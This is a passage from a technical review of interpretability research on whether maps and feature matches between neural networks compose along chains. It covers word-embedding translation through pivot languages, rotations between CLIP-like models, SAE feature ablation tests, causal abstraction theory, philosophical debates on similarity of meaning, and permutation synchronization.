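Small anchor sets are especially a problem for chains. Twenty anchors in a 384-dimensional space determine a rotation on at most 20 directions and leave the rest of the matrix arbitrary. If the second link uses other anchors, it may be accurate on a different set of 20 directions. Two random 20-dimensional subspaces of this space overlap by the equivalent of about one direction (20²/384). Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the overlap larger, but a composed map can still lose much of what each link gets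 right.

One simple way to compare a composed map with a direct one is to compare their matrices entry by entry, but this also counts differences along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Researchers more often use each map to carry A's activations on new inputs into C, then measure the cosine between the results and C's own activations. They also check whether the nearest item in C is the correct one, which is called retrieval. On the anchors used to fit the direct map, no other map of the same type can have a smaller squared error, but a composed map can do better on new inputs or under another score.

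### Translation through a third language

An early test used word embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns for each word from the words that occur near it. A linear map between two languages' vectors, fitted to a bilingual dictionary, can translate many words that are not in the dictionary. Alaux, Grave and colleagues (2018) reported in *Unsupervised Hyperalignment for Multilingual Word Embeddings* that a direct map from Italian to Portuguese translated 78.1% of test words correctly, compared with 70.7% for a map composed through English. They were not surprised by the loss, since the maps were fitted separately and nothing constrained them to agree.

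The loss was greater between Finnish and Hungarian, which are both hard to align with English. A direct map was 45.6% accurate, and the composed map was 31.9% accurate. The test may even have favoured the composed map. Alaux and colleagues built the test set from words that share an English translation when a pair of languages had no dictionary of its own, and Finnish and Hungarian are not among the six languages they list as having dictionaries for every pair.

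Much of the loss depended on how they chose the nearest word. In spaces with many dimensions, some words become hubs, meaning that they are the nearest neighbour of many unrelated words. An alternative score corrects for this:

2·cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y),

where r is a word's average cosine with its nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, so it loses some of its advantage. With ordinary nearest neighbours, composing maps typically cost 6 to 8 percentage points in experiments on three languages. With the corrected score, it cost about two. The composed maps had therefore placed many words close to the right translation, but a hub was slightly closer.

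*Learning Multilingual Word Embeddings in Latent Metric Space* (Jawanpuria, Balgovind and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of translating words through a third language. One multiplies the two maps and looks for the nearest word only at the end. The other finds the nearest word in the intermediate language, then maps that word's own vector to the final language. The second method is a chain of matches, so the comparison shows how much selecting a match at every step reduces accuracy. The two training dictionaries had no intermediate-language words in common, to limit the direct transfer of information between the end languages.

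| Route | Composed Procrustes maps | Nearest word at each step | Direct map fitted without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French–Italian–Portuguese | 74.2% | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| Italian–German–Spanish | 81.9% | 61.6% | 86.4% |
| Spanish–Portuguese–French | 82.5% | 79.9% | 84.6% |
| Average | 79.5% | 71.3% | 81.7% |

Choosing a German word at the intermediate step lowered the score by about 20 points. An Italian word's vector may land between several German words, and the composed map keeps that position, whereas replacing the vector with any one of those words loses it. With two other fitting methods, composing the maps also did better than choosing a word at each step in five of six cases. Chains of features could benefit in the same way if researchers carried a feature's direction through B without replacing it with one of B's own features.

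The direct maps in the table were more accurate on average than the composed Procrustes maps, even though they used no dictionary. The table has no results for direct maps fitted to a dictionary. Jawanpuria and colleagues obtained 82.0% by composing maps from their own method, which also learns how much weight to give each direction when comparing words. They concluded that errors can cascade through an intermediate language, and that fitting all the languages together reduces this.

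They drew no conclusion about which intermediate language works best. Each route has different end languages, so the design cannot separate the effect of the intermediate from the effect of the end languages. Alaux and colleagues did vary the intermediate, using some languages related to both ends and some distant from them, and found little effect. Their Finnish–Hungarian result suggests that the accuracy of the links matters more than how closely the languages are related.

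### Rotations between image–text models

The best results for composed maps come from Gupta and colleagues, whose theorem predicts that contrastive image–text models at their optimum differ by a single rotation or reflection. They studied SigLIP, FLAVA, OpenAI's CLIP models, and a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-400M dataset. Fitting a Procrustes map to images raised the cosine similarity between two models' embeddings of the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same map aligned the models' text embeddings, although it was fitted only to images.

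To test composition, they took three models at a time and compared Q_AB·Q_BC with the direct map Q_AC. They repeated this on three image collections:

- Caltech-101, with 4,128 training images of objects in 100 classes
- CIFAR-100, with 50,000 small training images, also in 100 classes
- Oxford Pets, with 2,944 training images of 37 cat and dog breeds

In every group of three models, the composed map performed almost as well as the direct one, and in some cases better. The measures included the cosine between matching embeddings, whether the nearest image or text belonged to the right class, and three kinds of image classification, in which a model assigns an image to the class whose text description is closest.

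One of these classification measures is a weak test of the map. It uses the same map to move A's images and texts into C's space, then compares them with each other. A rotation doesn't change the dot products between them, so even a wrong rotation would largely preserve A's accuracy. The researchers also shift the embeddings to C's average position, which can change the result slightly. Comparing A's mapped images with C's own texts is a stricter test because it only works if the rotation is right.

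Gupta and colleagues attribute the cases in which the composed map was better to the intermediate model's stronger geometry. A rotation cannot give A's embeddings information that they lack, so a strong intermediate can help only by making the rotation or the shift more accurate. If B represents the images with less noise than A and C do, composing the fits from A to B and from B to C could give a more accurate rotation than fitting A to C directly. This is consistent with the earlier model of noisy copies of one source, in which a clean intermediate degrades the chain less than a poor one.

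The researchers also mapped embeddings from A to B and back. The two Procrustes maps would cancel exactly if fitted to the same anchors, so they fitted each map to its own random 95% of the training pairs. Classification accuracy after the round trip was nearly the same as before. But two such samples share about 95% of their anchors, so the test mainly shows that the fit is stable when a few anchors change. A loop through three models would be more informative, because its maps do not cancel by construction.

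Images from 10 to 15 breeds in Oxford Pets were enough to fit a rotation that aligned the other breeds nearly as well as one fitted to all the breeds. A rotation fitted to pets also worked on the objects in Caltech-101. The two maps in a chain can therefore be fitted to different images and still be accurate in the same parts of the space.

### A composition that failed

*On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (Sarkar, 2026) reports the opposite result with a different kind of map. It composed a map from DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, to the small text model MiniLM with a map from MiniLM to a second text model, mpnet. For each of 1,000 captioned photographs, the test checked whether the nearest caption in mpnet's space was the photograph's own. The composed map was right for 0.3% of the photographs and the direct map for 1.3%, while guessing would be right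 for 0.1%.

Sarkar used functional maps, which researchers in computer graphics developed to match three-dimensional shapes. A functional map carries functions, rather than points, from one space to another, where a function assigns a number to every input. The method first builds a graph by connecting each input to its 15 nearest neighbours in a network's activation space. It then finds a set of basic functions on the graph and orders them from smooth to jagged. A smooth function has similar values on neighbouring inputs. For example, it might change gradually from outdoor scenes to indoor ones.

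The method keeps the 50 smoothest non-constant functions and describes any other function as a weighted sum of them. A functional map is a 50 × 50 matrix that converts a function's coefficients in one network into the coefficients for the same function in the other. To fit it, Sarkar placed a smooth bump around each anchor and required the map to send each bump in one network to the corresponding bump in the other. Further terms in the fit favour small entries and maps that send smooth functions to equally smooth ones. Multiplying the matrices of two functional maps composes them.

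Even perfectly fitted functional maps can lose information when composed. Let Φ_A, Φ_B and Φ_C hold the 50 functions of each network as columns. With every input paired, the exact map from A to B is Φ_BᵀΦ_A, and the composed map is

Φ_Cᵀ(Φ_BΦ_Bᵀ)Φ_A,

whereas the direct map is Φ_CᵀΦ_A. The matrix in brackets removes everything that B's 50 smoothest functions cannot express. A distinction that is smooth in both A and C but jagged in B therefore survives in the direct map and disappears from the composed one.

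The links in the experiment were also poorly determined. Each had only 20 anchors, which give 20 × 50 = 1,000 equations for the 2,500 entries of the matrix. The rest depended on the other terms in the fit, one of which assumed that smooth functions in one model correspond to equally smooth functions in the other. Sarkar found that this was false for DINOv2 and MiniLM. The map between these two models was also far from a rotation. In a fit with 50 anchors, Sarkar's measure of the departure from a rotation was 70, compared with less than 0.1 for well-matched shapes. With 50 functions, a value of 70 means that the map stretched at least one direction by a factor of at least about 22. If the second link stretches directions in this way, it magnifies the errors of the first.

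Sarkar attributes the poor result to the low quality of both links and says the composed error is bounded by the product of the link errors. That bound cannot hold in general, because it would make the composed error zero whenever one link was perfect, however large the other link's error. But Sarkar's main point, that composing poor links gives a poor result, does not depend on the bound.

The gap between the composed and direct maps is less certain than the percentages suggest. The composed map matched 3 of 1,000 photographs correctly and the direct map matched 13, using one random choice of anchors. The test also apparently included the anchors, so the direct map would have been given 20 of the correct pairs, enough to account for all 13 of its successes. Each link of the composed map drew its 20 anchors independently, so on average fewer than one photograph would have been an anchor for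 both links. A test that excluded all the anchors would show how much of the gap comes from composition.

The same problem affects Sarkar's comparison with Procrustes maps. Between DINOv2 and MiniLM, Procrustes retrieved the right text for 2.1% of photographs with 20 anchors, 12.1% with 100 and 55.5% with 500. The anchors alone make up 2%, 10% and 50% of the test, so these figures are weak evidence that a rotation between the two models works on new photographs. Functional maps performed much worse with the larger sets, at 2.2% with 100 anchors and 4.3% with 500, so they failed to retrieve the right text for most of their own anchors.

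### Carrying features between language models

Maps are most useful for studying transitivity when they carry individual features. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps (a matrix plus a constant offset) between the activations of language models of different sizes. They used the maps to transfer whole SAEs, steering vectors and probes (simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations). Starting from an SAE transferred from a smaller model reduced the compute needed to train one for a larger model by up to about 50%. Transferred probes and steering vectors recovered much of the performance of those made for the target model.

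The algebra of such a transfer shows what a chain would involve. Suppose h_B ≈ M·h_A + m carries activations from A to B, and h_A ≈ N·h_B + n carries them back. An SAE of A, with encoder E and decoder D, can then run on B's activations:

z = σ(E(N·h_B + n) + b),  ĥ_B = M(Dz + c) + m.

The transferred SAE has encoder EN and decoder MD. Each feature keeps its index, so it doesn't have to be matched with one of B's own features. Repeating the procedure with maps between B and C gives an SAE for C, which one could compare with an SAE transferred directly from A.

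For a transferred feature, the backward map determines when it is active and the forward map determines what it adds. If M and N are not inverses, the feature's encoder and decoder no longer match as they did in A. Least-squares maps fitted separately in each direction are generally not inverses, because both shrink their predictions, and each further link adds to the mismatch. Rotations avoid this mismatch, but they may fit less closely when two language models represent the same properties at different scales.

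The main results of Chen and colleagues cover only single transfers between two models, so they do not establish that transfers compose. They do suggest which features a chain of transfers might preserve. Features for meaning transferred noticeably differently from features for text structure, while certain classes of features with a specific function kept their roles, so a map can work well for some features and poorly for others.

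### Why some chains of maps work

The rotations that Gupta and colleagues composed had several advantages over Sarkar's functional maps. Each rotation was accurate on its own and had thousands of anchors. The models they aligned had all learned to match images with text, whereas Sarkar's included DINOv2, which had never seen text, and MiniLM, which had never seen images. Because the studies differ in several ways, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of each difference.

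The accuracy of the links probably matters most. *Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured it for vision models trained separately on the same objects from different viewpoints. The models learn by predicting their own representations of hidden parts of an image. With viewpoints 160° apart, a linear map from one model's activations explained 89% of the variance in the other's on new images. If two such links had unrelated errors, the composed map would explain roughly 0.89², or 79%. With other training methods, links explained between 61% and 99% of the variance on the same collection of images, which would fall to about 37% and 97% after two steps.

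However, a moderately good fit does not show that two models have learned the same things about objects. When the researchers shuffled the images' pixels, which destroys all shapes, a linear map still explained 62% of the variance. Some of what a chain carries may therefore be simple properties such as overall brightness.

The type of map matters because errors pass through later links. Gupta and colleagues found that unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks brought image embeddings closer together than rotations did, but gave lower image classification accuracy when applied to text. They did not compose these flexible maps. In a chain, each later map receives the slightly wrong output of the previous link. A rotation keeps that error the same size, but a flexible map could enlarge it because the input may differ from anything in its training data.

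Gupta and colleagues found that maps worked better between models that differed only in design than between models trained on different data. A chain would therefore work better through an intermediate model trained similarly to both end models, provided it also represents what they have in common. A weak or small intermediate may not represent all of this. If the end models A and C have 768 dimensions and the intermediate B has 512, the composed map can preserve at most 512 independent directions, even if A and C are identical.

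### When retrieval succeeds but features are mixed

Most of these tests score whole vectors, so a composed map can pass them while sending individual features to the wrong place. Suppose an image's embedding is the sum of 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. A composed map carries 99 of them correctly but sends the last, a feature for dog snouts, to the direction that C uses for cat ears, which the image does not contain. The mapped embedding still has a cosine of 0.99 with the correct one. If its cosine with every other image's embedding in C is at most 0.9, retrieval finds the right image. But the mapped snout feature has a cosine of 0 with its correct direction, and anyone who used the map to transfer labels would label C's cat-ear feature "dog snouts".

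Class-level scores are an even weaker test. On Oxford Pets, an image counts as correct if its nearest neighbour shows any animal of the same breed, so a map could confuse features for pose, lighting or background without lowering its score. Gupta and colleagues report that their direct maps preserve some finer attributes, including pose, but their results for composed maps cover only classes and whole embeddings.

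These experiments could test features directly with only a small addition. Suppose d is the direction of a feature in A, written as a row vector. One can map d to C through B, which gives d·Q_AB·Q_BC, or directly, which gives d·Q_AC, and report the cosine between the two results for every feature instead of an average over inputs. A low cosine would identify a feature whose direction in C depends on whether it is mapped through B, even when retrieval is almost perfect.

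## Whether a chain of matches preserves what a feature does

Even when a composed map sends a feature in network A to the right direction in network C, the two features may not do the same thing. A researcher might want a label for the feature in A to be true of its match in C, or might want to ablate the feature in A and have the corresponding edit work in C. A chain of matches may be good enough for labeling but not for editing, because "the same meaning" covers several properties, and features can share some of them without sharing others.

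### Four senses of "same meaning"

Two matched features can have the same meaning in at least four senses:

- they are active on the same inputs
- their decoder directions point the same way
- they get the same description
- ablating either one changes the network's output in the same way

If two SAEs describe the same layer of one network, features that match exactly in the first two senses also match in the fourth. They have the same activations and directions, so they add the same vectors to the layer, and removing either has the same effect. Having the same direction alone is not enough. When Li ablated features and their counterparts in the shuffled SAE copies described earlier, none of the 640 pairs had similar effects.

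Features can also be active on the same inputs and have different effects. For example, two features of a language model might both activate on opening quotation marks, but one helps later layers predict the closing mark and the other helps them predict who is speaking. Someone who saw only the text that activates them would describe both the same way. Yet their decoder directions could be perpendicular, and ablating them would change different predictions.

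Li found real pairs of features that have the same name but different effects. Li named a feature after an object category, such as dogs, if at least half of its total activation on a set of photographs fell inside the outlines of those objects. Among pairs in which both features had names but ablating them had different effects, the names agreed in all 12 pairs in one experiment and 17 of 18 in another. More than nine in ten features had no name, so Li drew no conclusion about how often features keep their names.

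Conversely, features that point in different directions can have the same effect if later layers don't use the part that differs. Suppose one feature adds a vector v to the activations and another adds v + w, where w is perpendicular to v, equally long, and in a direction that later layers don't use. The cosine between the two is only 0.71, but ablating either gives the same output. Two features that later layers don't use at all would also count as having the same effect, since both have none. A test of effects therefore needs a minimum effect size. Li set one, and every sampled feature met it.

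A chain that preserves meaning in one of these senses may lose it in another. The SAE Match experiment, for instance, graded composed matches only by the features' descriptions, so it did not test whether the features at the two ends have the same effect.

### Ablating a feature and its match

Li tested single matches for the fourth sense in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP. Both divide an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch over twelve layers. In each of three settings, which differed in encoder, layer or SAE size, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 features from each. Li used the Hungarian algorithm to match features one to one between each pair of SAEs by decoder cosine. Each of the 640 sampled features had a partner in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 feature pairs per setting.

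For each pair, Li ablated the first feature, ran the rest of the encoder and recorded the change in its output, δ. Then Li went back to the original activations, ablated the partner instead, and recorded that change, δ′. The error of the pair is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where the sums run over 500 images that the SAEs had not seen in training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. For example, a partner that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

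| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Average number active per patch | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Of these, pairs that failed | 208 (41%) | 281 (21%) | 226 (11%) |
| Features that passed with all four partners, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

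The large gap between the settings does not depend on the choice of 0.25 as the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, 7.5% of pairs passed in layer 6 of DINOv2 and 61.1% in layer 11. With a tolerance of 0.5, the shares were 16.3% and 74.9%.

Almost no pair passed in the controls. Li matched the sampled features with SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training, and in each setting none of the 3,200 pairs passed. Other SAEs were trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, and one of the 5,120 pairs passed across the two settings that included them. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed.

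The results give less support to matching features by direction. The two cosines in the table are between the two features' decoder directions and between their encoder rows, and 0.7 is Paulo and Belrose's threshold. Every pair that passed was above 0.7 on both cosines, but 11% to 41% of the pairs above the threshold failed.

An error formula for the edited layer helps explain these failures. Li compared the vectors that the two features add to the activations, before any later layer processes them. Their error is

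layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and r is the size of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest when r equals cρ, and it is then 1 − (cρ)². A layer error of 0.25 or less therefore requires cρ to be at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the layer error is at least 0.51, even if the two features are always active together in the same proportions. The tolerance allows two directions to differ by at most 30°, whereas the usual threshold allows 46°.

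This formula also provides a faster check, because it does not require running the later layers. Li predicted that a pair would pass the full test if its layer error was at most 0.25. The prediction was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule that used only the decoder and encoder cosines was wrong for 57 to 86. In layer 6 of DINOv2, the layer check added 0.01 seconds per pair, and the full test added 1.08 seconds. Li devised the check after seeing the main results, but it kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of features.

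The check can still miss a difference that later layers enlarge. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it. The two features added similar vectors, but the relative difference grew from 0.42 at the edited layer to 0.67 at the output.

Feature splitting does not seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried replacing the single partner with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE, fitted to reproduce what the first feature adds. With these sums, 345, 1,104 and 1,852 pairs passed (in the order of the table), only slightly more than with single partners. A chain that kept several partners at each step would therefore probably recover few of the lost matches.

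The features that pass tend to be the same ones in every SAE. If the four results for each feature were independent, we would expect about 0, 19 and 153 features to pass with all four partners, but 50, 211 and 368 did. This fits the recurrence pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

However, these counts come from comparing one SAE with each of four others, so they do not show that the four partners agree with one another. Suppose a feature of A has a partner in B with half its effect and a partner in C with one and a half times its effect. Both matches pass, but C's feature has three times the effect of B's, and comparing B with C gives an error of 4. Li also did not check whether the assignment between two of the other SAEs pairs a feature's partners with each other. The experiment already ablated both partners on the same images, so measuring their agreement would mainly require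 comparing the effects.

### How the error grows along a chain

If both links in a chain just pass and A's feature has an effect of size 1, the effect of B's feature can differ by 0.5 and be as large as 1.5. The second link then allows a further difference of half that size, or 0.75, so the effects at the two ends can differ by 1.25. That gives an error of 1.25², or about 1.56, which is more than six times the tolerance. This happens when each feature has the same kind of effect as the one before but is 50% stronger, so that the last has 2.25 times the effect of the first.

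More generally, let e be the square root of a link's error, so that e is 0.5 for a link that just passes. For two links,

e_AC ≤ (1 + e_AB)(1 + e_BC) − 1.

In a chain of two equal links, each link needs an e of at most 0.22, which corresponds to an error of 0.05, to guarantee that the two ends pass. In a chain of three, each link's error must be at most 0.02.

The error in real chains may be smaller than 1.56. If the differences at the two links are perpendicular to each other, and the first is perpendicular to the effect of A's feature, their squares add, and the error between A and C is 0.25 + 0.25 × 1.25, or 0.56, which still fails. If the three effects are equally noisy copies of one source, the error between A and C is 0.25, the same as for each link. The same features tend to pass in every SAE, which makes a shared source plausible for them, but only comparing the partners could confirm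 it.

The result also depends on the direction of the chain. When a matched feature has half the effect of the original, the error is 0.25 and the pair passes. In the other direction the effect doubles, the error is 1, and the same pair fails. A researcher who wants to carry edits in both directions therefore has to test each one.

Li could compare effects directly because all the SAEs describe one encoder, whose outputs share the same coordinates. Two separately trained encoders have unrelated output coordinates, so comparing effects would require a map between their outputs, which would add its own errors. Language models that use the same tokens avoid this problem because they all output probabilities over the same set of possible next tokens.

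### Exact and approximate causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction describes when two models of a system agree about the effects of interventions. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines an exact version of this agreement, which the survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) treats as a foundation for work on explaining neural networks. The definition uses a function τ to translate states of the first model into states of the second, and a function ω to translate interventions. The transformation is exact if intervening in the first model and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the second.

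For matched features, ω turns the ablation of a feature into the ablation of its match, and τ translates the outputs. An exact match between A and B then means that

τ(output of A after ablating a) = output of B after ablating b.

Let τ′ translate B's outputs into C's, and let the match of b in C be c. If that match is exact too, applying τ′ to both sides gives

τ′(τ(output of A after ablating a)) = output of C after ablating c.

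The composed match therefore preserves the effect exactly. Rubenstein and colleagues prove the general result, that a composition of exact transformations is itself exact.

Their definition requires more than agreement on single-feature ablations, the only kind Li ran. Ablating two features extends the ablation of either one, and ω has to preserve this order among the interventions it covers. If researchers want to ablate features together, the translated effects must also agree for the joint ablations. Two features can each match their partners and still interact differently in the later layers than their partners do.

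Merging two variables can make an exact transformation impossible. For example, researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but got conflicting results from experiments on its effect. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the fact that total cholesterol combines LDL, which is harmful, with HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so the effect of "raising total cholesterol" is not well defined. The same problem arises if an intermediate network B has one feature where A and C each have two. Ablating B's feature removes both properties, and no ablation of a single feature in B removes only one of them.

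In *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern extend the theory to models that agree only approximately, which they consider the more realistic case. Their example is a climate model that summarises detailed wind and sea-temperature measurements from the Pacific in two variables. Many detailed wind patterns correspond to one high-level pattern, and the simple model predicts their effects only approximately. Matched features are similar, since ablating a feature removes different amounts from different patches, and its match reproduces the effect better on some images than on others.

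When agreement is only approximate, the choice of error measure determines whether the errors of the links limit the error of the whole chain. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) shows that Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common way to compare probability distributions, gives no such limit. Two links can have arbitrarily small divergences while the divergence between the ends of the chain is arbitrarily large.

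Suppose that after corresponding ablations, three language models assign probabilities of 10%, 1% and one in a billion to "Paris" as the next word. If we count only whether the next word is "Paris", the divergence is 0.14 from the first model to the second and 0.15 from the second to the third. From the first to the third it is 1.75, about six times the sum. Each link looks acceptable, even though a word that is quite likely under the first model is practically impossible under the last.

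Other measures limit how much error accumulates. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* proposes a measure under which two simplifications with errors of 0.2 and 0.22 combine into one with an error of 0.37, less than the sum of 0.42. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (2022) uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence, because the error of a composition is then at most the sum of the errors of its parts.

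*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proves a similar limit for another measure, provided the links are tested with compatible interventions. Someone who tests the link from A to B by ablating common features and the link from B to C by ablating rare ones cannot add the two errors to limit the error of the whole chain.

Li's error grows faster than the sum of the links' errors because each link's difference is relative to the effect at that link's starting point. If both differences were relative to the effect of A's feature, two differences of 0.5 would add up to at most 1, instead of 1.25. Even then, both links could pass and a direct comparison of the first and last features could still fail.

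### Can meanings be similar without anything being identical?

Philosophers argued about sameness of meaning between networks well before researchers matched SAE features. Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's position in a network's activation space captures its meaning, so concepts that lie close together have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that closeness is defined only within a single space. To call a concept in one network close to a concept in another, one must first establish that the dimensions of the two spaces mean the same thing. Similarity of meaning would then depend on identity of meaning, which it was supposed to replace. The same difficulty arises for separately trained networks, because their coordinates are unrelated.

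Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that one can compare the networks without matching their dimensions. Their method measures how far apart each network places every pair of inputs, then correlates one network's distances with the other's. The networks can therefore differ in the number and order of their neurons. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, later used this kind of comparison to relate brain activity, behaviour and computational models.

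Laakso and Cottrell tested the method by training small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The samples came in four encodings, which stood for different sensory systems. Distances correlated at more than 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and three of the encodings gave correlations above 0.8 with one another. In a second experiment, networks with between 3 and 10 hidden neurons had an average correlation of 0.93 if they shared an encoding. The correlation across two different encodings was only about 0.3, which the researchers thought was most likely due to shorter training.

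This method still relies on identity, but of inputs instead of dimensions, so one has to know which activations in the two networks belong to the same colour sample. This is an improvement for chains because identity of inputs is transitive. If A, B and C all process the same samples, a sample matched from A to B and then from B to C remains the same sample. The similarity scores can fall along the chain, as other correlations can. Two links of 0.87 guarantee a correlation of at least 0.51 between the ends, and two links of 0.8 guarantee at least 0.28.

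Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argued that the states of two networks can correspond without meaning the same thing. They imagine a group of neurons whose activity causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, were part of a larger brain, their activity might have a different function or none, depending on what else they were connected to.

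The same can happen in artificial networks. Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers but different weights after them. The distances in their hidden layers match exactly, with a correlation of 1, but ablating the same direction can have a different effect in each network, because distances within a layer don't show how later layers use it. The objection is therefore correct on this point, and a chain of such comparisons could be perfect at every link without preserving a feature's effect. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly criticise representational similarity analysis, arguing that contradictory findings could arise from incorrect inferences about mechanism. The colour networks were a favourable case in this respect because they all had to produce the same five labels.

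Fodor and Lepore also argue that things that are merely similar are always similar in some respect, and that this respect can change from one link of a chain to the next. In their example, cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not similar to explosions. A polysemantic neuron in an intermediate network breaks a chain of matches in the same way.

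They conclude that similarity of meaning cannot replace identity of meaning in a theory of meaning. Matching features requires less than such a theory does. If every link in a chain compares features in the same respect, the errors of the links limit how far the chain can drift. For example, someone who compared cats, leopards and explosions only by how dangerous they are would see that the match between cats and leopards is the weak link.

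However, comparing features in the same respect along a chain requires something that is the same in every network. In Li's experiment this is the encoder's output, and in the colour experiments it is the set of samples. Fodor and Lepore are therefore right that similarity depends on something being identical, but for networks this can be the inputs or outputs, which researchers can check without knowing what any neuron means.

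Differences in background knowledge are harder to deal with. Fodor and Lepore describe two people whose concepts of Nebraska differ only in that one person believes Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while the other has never heard of Guadalajara. They ask how many such differences two concepts can have and still be similar, and see no principled answer. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations cannot answer this challenge.

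Successive versions of a language model could raise the same problem. Suppose each version learns new facts about Nebraska and stores them in the same feature. On older texts, the feature may be active in the same places in every version, and each version may match the next closely. But ablating the feature in the last version would also remove facts that the first version never had, and a comparison on the older texts alone might not reveal this difference.

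## Methods that make many correspondences agree

When researchers match each pair of networks separately, a feature in network A can match one feature in network C directly and a different one through network B. Several methods prevent this by matching all the networks together. They fit one map from each network to a shared reference space, which some papers call a universe, and the map between any two networks goes from the first network to that space and then to the second.

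### Why every loop closes

Let Ω_A be the matrix that carries A's activations into the shared space. If it is a permutation or a rotation, its transpose carries them back, so the map from A to B is M_AB = Ω_AΩ_Bᵀ. Then

M_AB·M_BC = Ω_A(Ω_BᵀΩ_B)Ω_Cᵀ = Ω_AΩ_Cᵀ = M_AC,
M_AB·M_BC·M_CA = M_AC·M_CA = Ω_A(Ω_CᵀΩ_C)Ω_Aᵀ = I.

The intermediate network cancels out, so the composed map equals the direct map, and every loop returns each feature to itself. The same holds for other invertible maps, with the inverse in place of the transpose.

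Conversely, if a set of pairwise maps closes every loop, one can take network A as the reference and use each network's map to A as its map to the shared space. Five networks have ten pairwise maps, but only four of them are independent if the loops close. If all ten are fitted separately, the other six can be inconsistent with those four.

The simplest reference is one of the networks, but the result then depends on which one. Crisostomi and colleagues merged five image classifiers by reordering the neurons of four to match the fifth, then averaging the weights. The merged network's accuracy varied widely with the choice of reference and fell to 65% for one choice. The matches close every loop whichever network is the reference, so testing for closure could not have identified the best reference. The methods below build the reference from all the networks instead.

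### Repairing pairwise matches

Permutation synchronization starts from one-to-one assignments computed separately for each pair and searches for a consistent set close to them. It comes largely from computer vision, where it is used to match points across different pictures of an object. *Robust Multi-object Matching via Iterative Reweighting of the Graph Connection Laplacian* (2020) formalizes the problem. Each object i has an unknown permutation P_i, the true match between i and j is P_iP_jᵀ, and the task is to recover the permutations from observed matches, some of which may be wrong.

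Pachauri, Kondor and Singh proposed a solution based on eigenvectors in 2013. Suppose there are n networks with m features each. Put all the pairwise assignments into one large matrix T, as n × n blocks. If they are consistent, T = PPᵀ, where P stacks the permutations P₁ to Pₙ. Since PᵀP = nI, T has m eigenvalues equal to n and the rest equal to 0, and the leading eigenvectors span the same space as the columns of P. Wrong matches disturb these eigenvectors, but unrelated errors partly average out. The procedure is as follows:

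1. Match every pair of networks and build T.
2. Compute the m leading eigenvectors and split them into one block per network.
3. Multiply each block by the transpose of the first network's block, which removes an arbitrary rotation, and use the Hungarian algorithm to turn the result into a permutation.
4. Replace each original assignment with P_iP_jᵀ.

This gives an approximate answer. Tang (2016), in *Initialization and Coordinate Optimization for Multi-way Matching*, notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently, and argues that such approximations have the drawback of optimising a different objective from the intended one. Tang instead starts by connecting all the sets of items through a tree of their strongest pairwise matches, which is consistent because a tree has no loops. The method then improves the permutations step by step.

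Synchronization has to change some of the original matches, and the data may not determine which. In the earlier example of three SAEs whose features lie in a plane, each turned by 40° from the last, the three separate assignments have a total similarity of 6.89, but following them around the loop doesn't return every feature to itself. Three consistent solutions tie for the best total, 5.12, and each replaces a different one of the assignments with a much worse one. The replaced assignment wasn't an error, since each original was the best available for its pair.

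Networks may also lack some of one another's features. Bernard, Cremers and Thunberg (2021), in *Sparse Quadratic Optimisation over the Stiefel Manifold with Application to Permutation Synchronisation*, handle this with a shared space that contains every distinct point found in any object. For networks, P_A would have one row for each feature of A and one column for each feature in the shared space, with a single 1 in every row. Composing two matches gives

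(P_AP_Bᵀ)(P_BP_Cᵀ) = P_A(P_BᵀP_B)P_Cᵀ.

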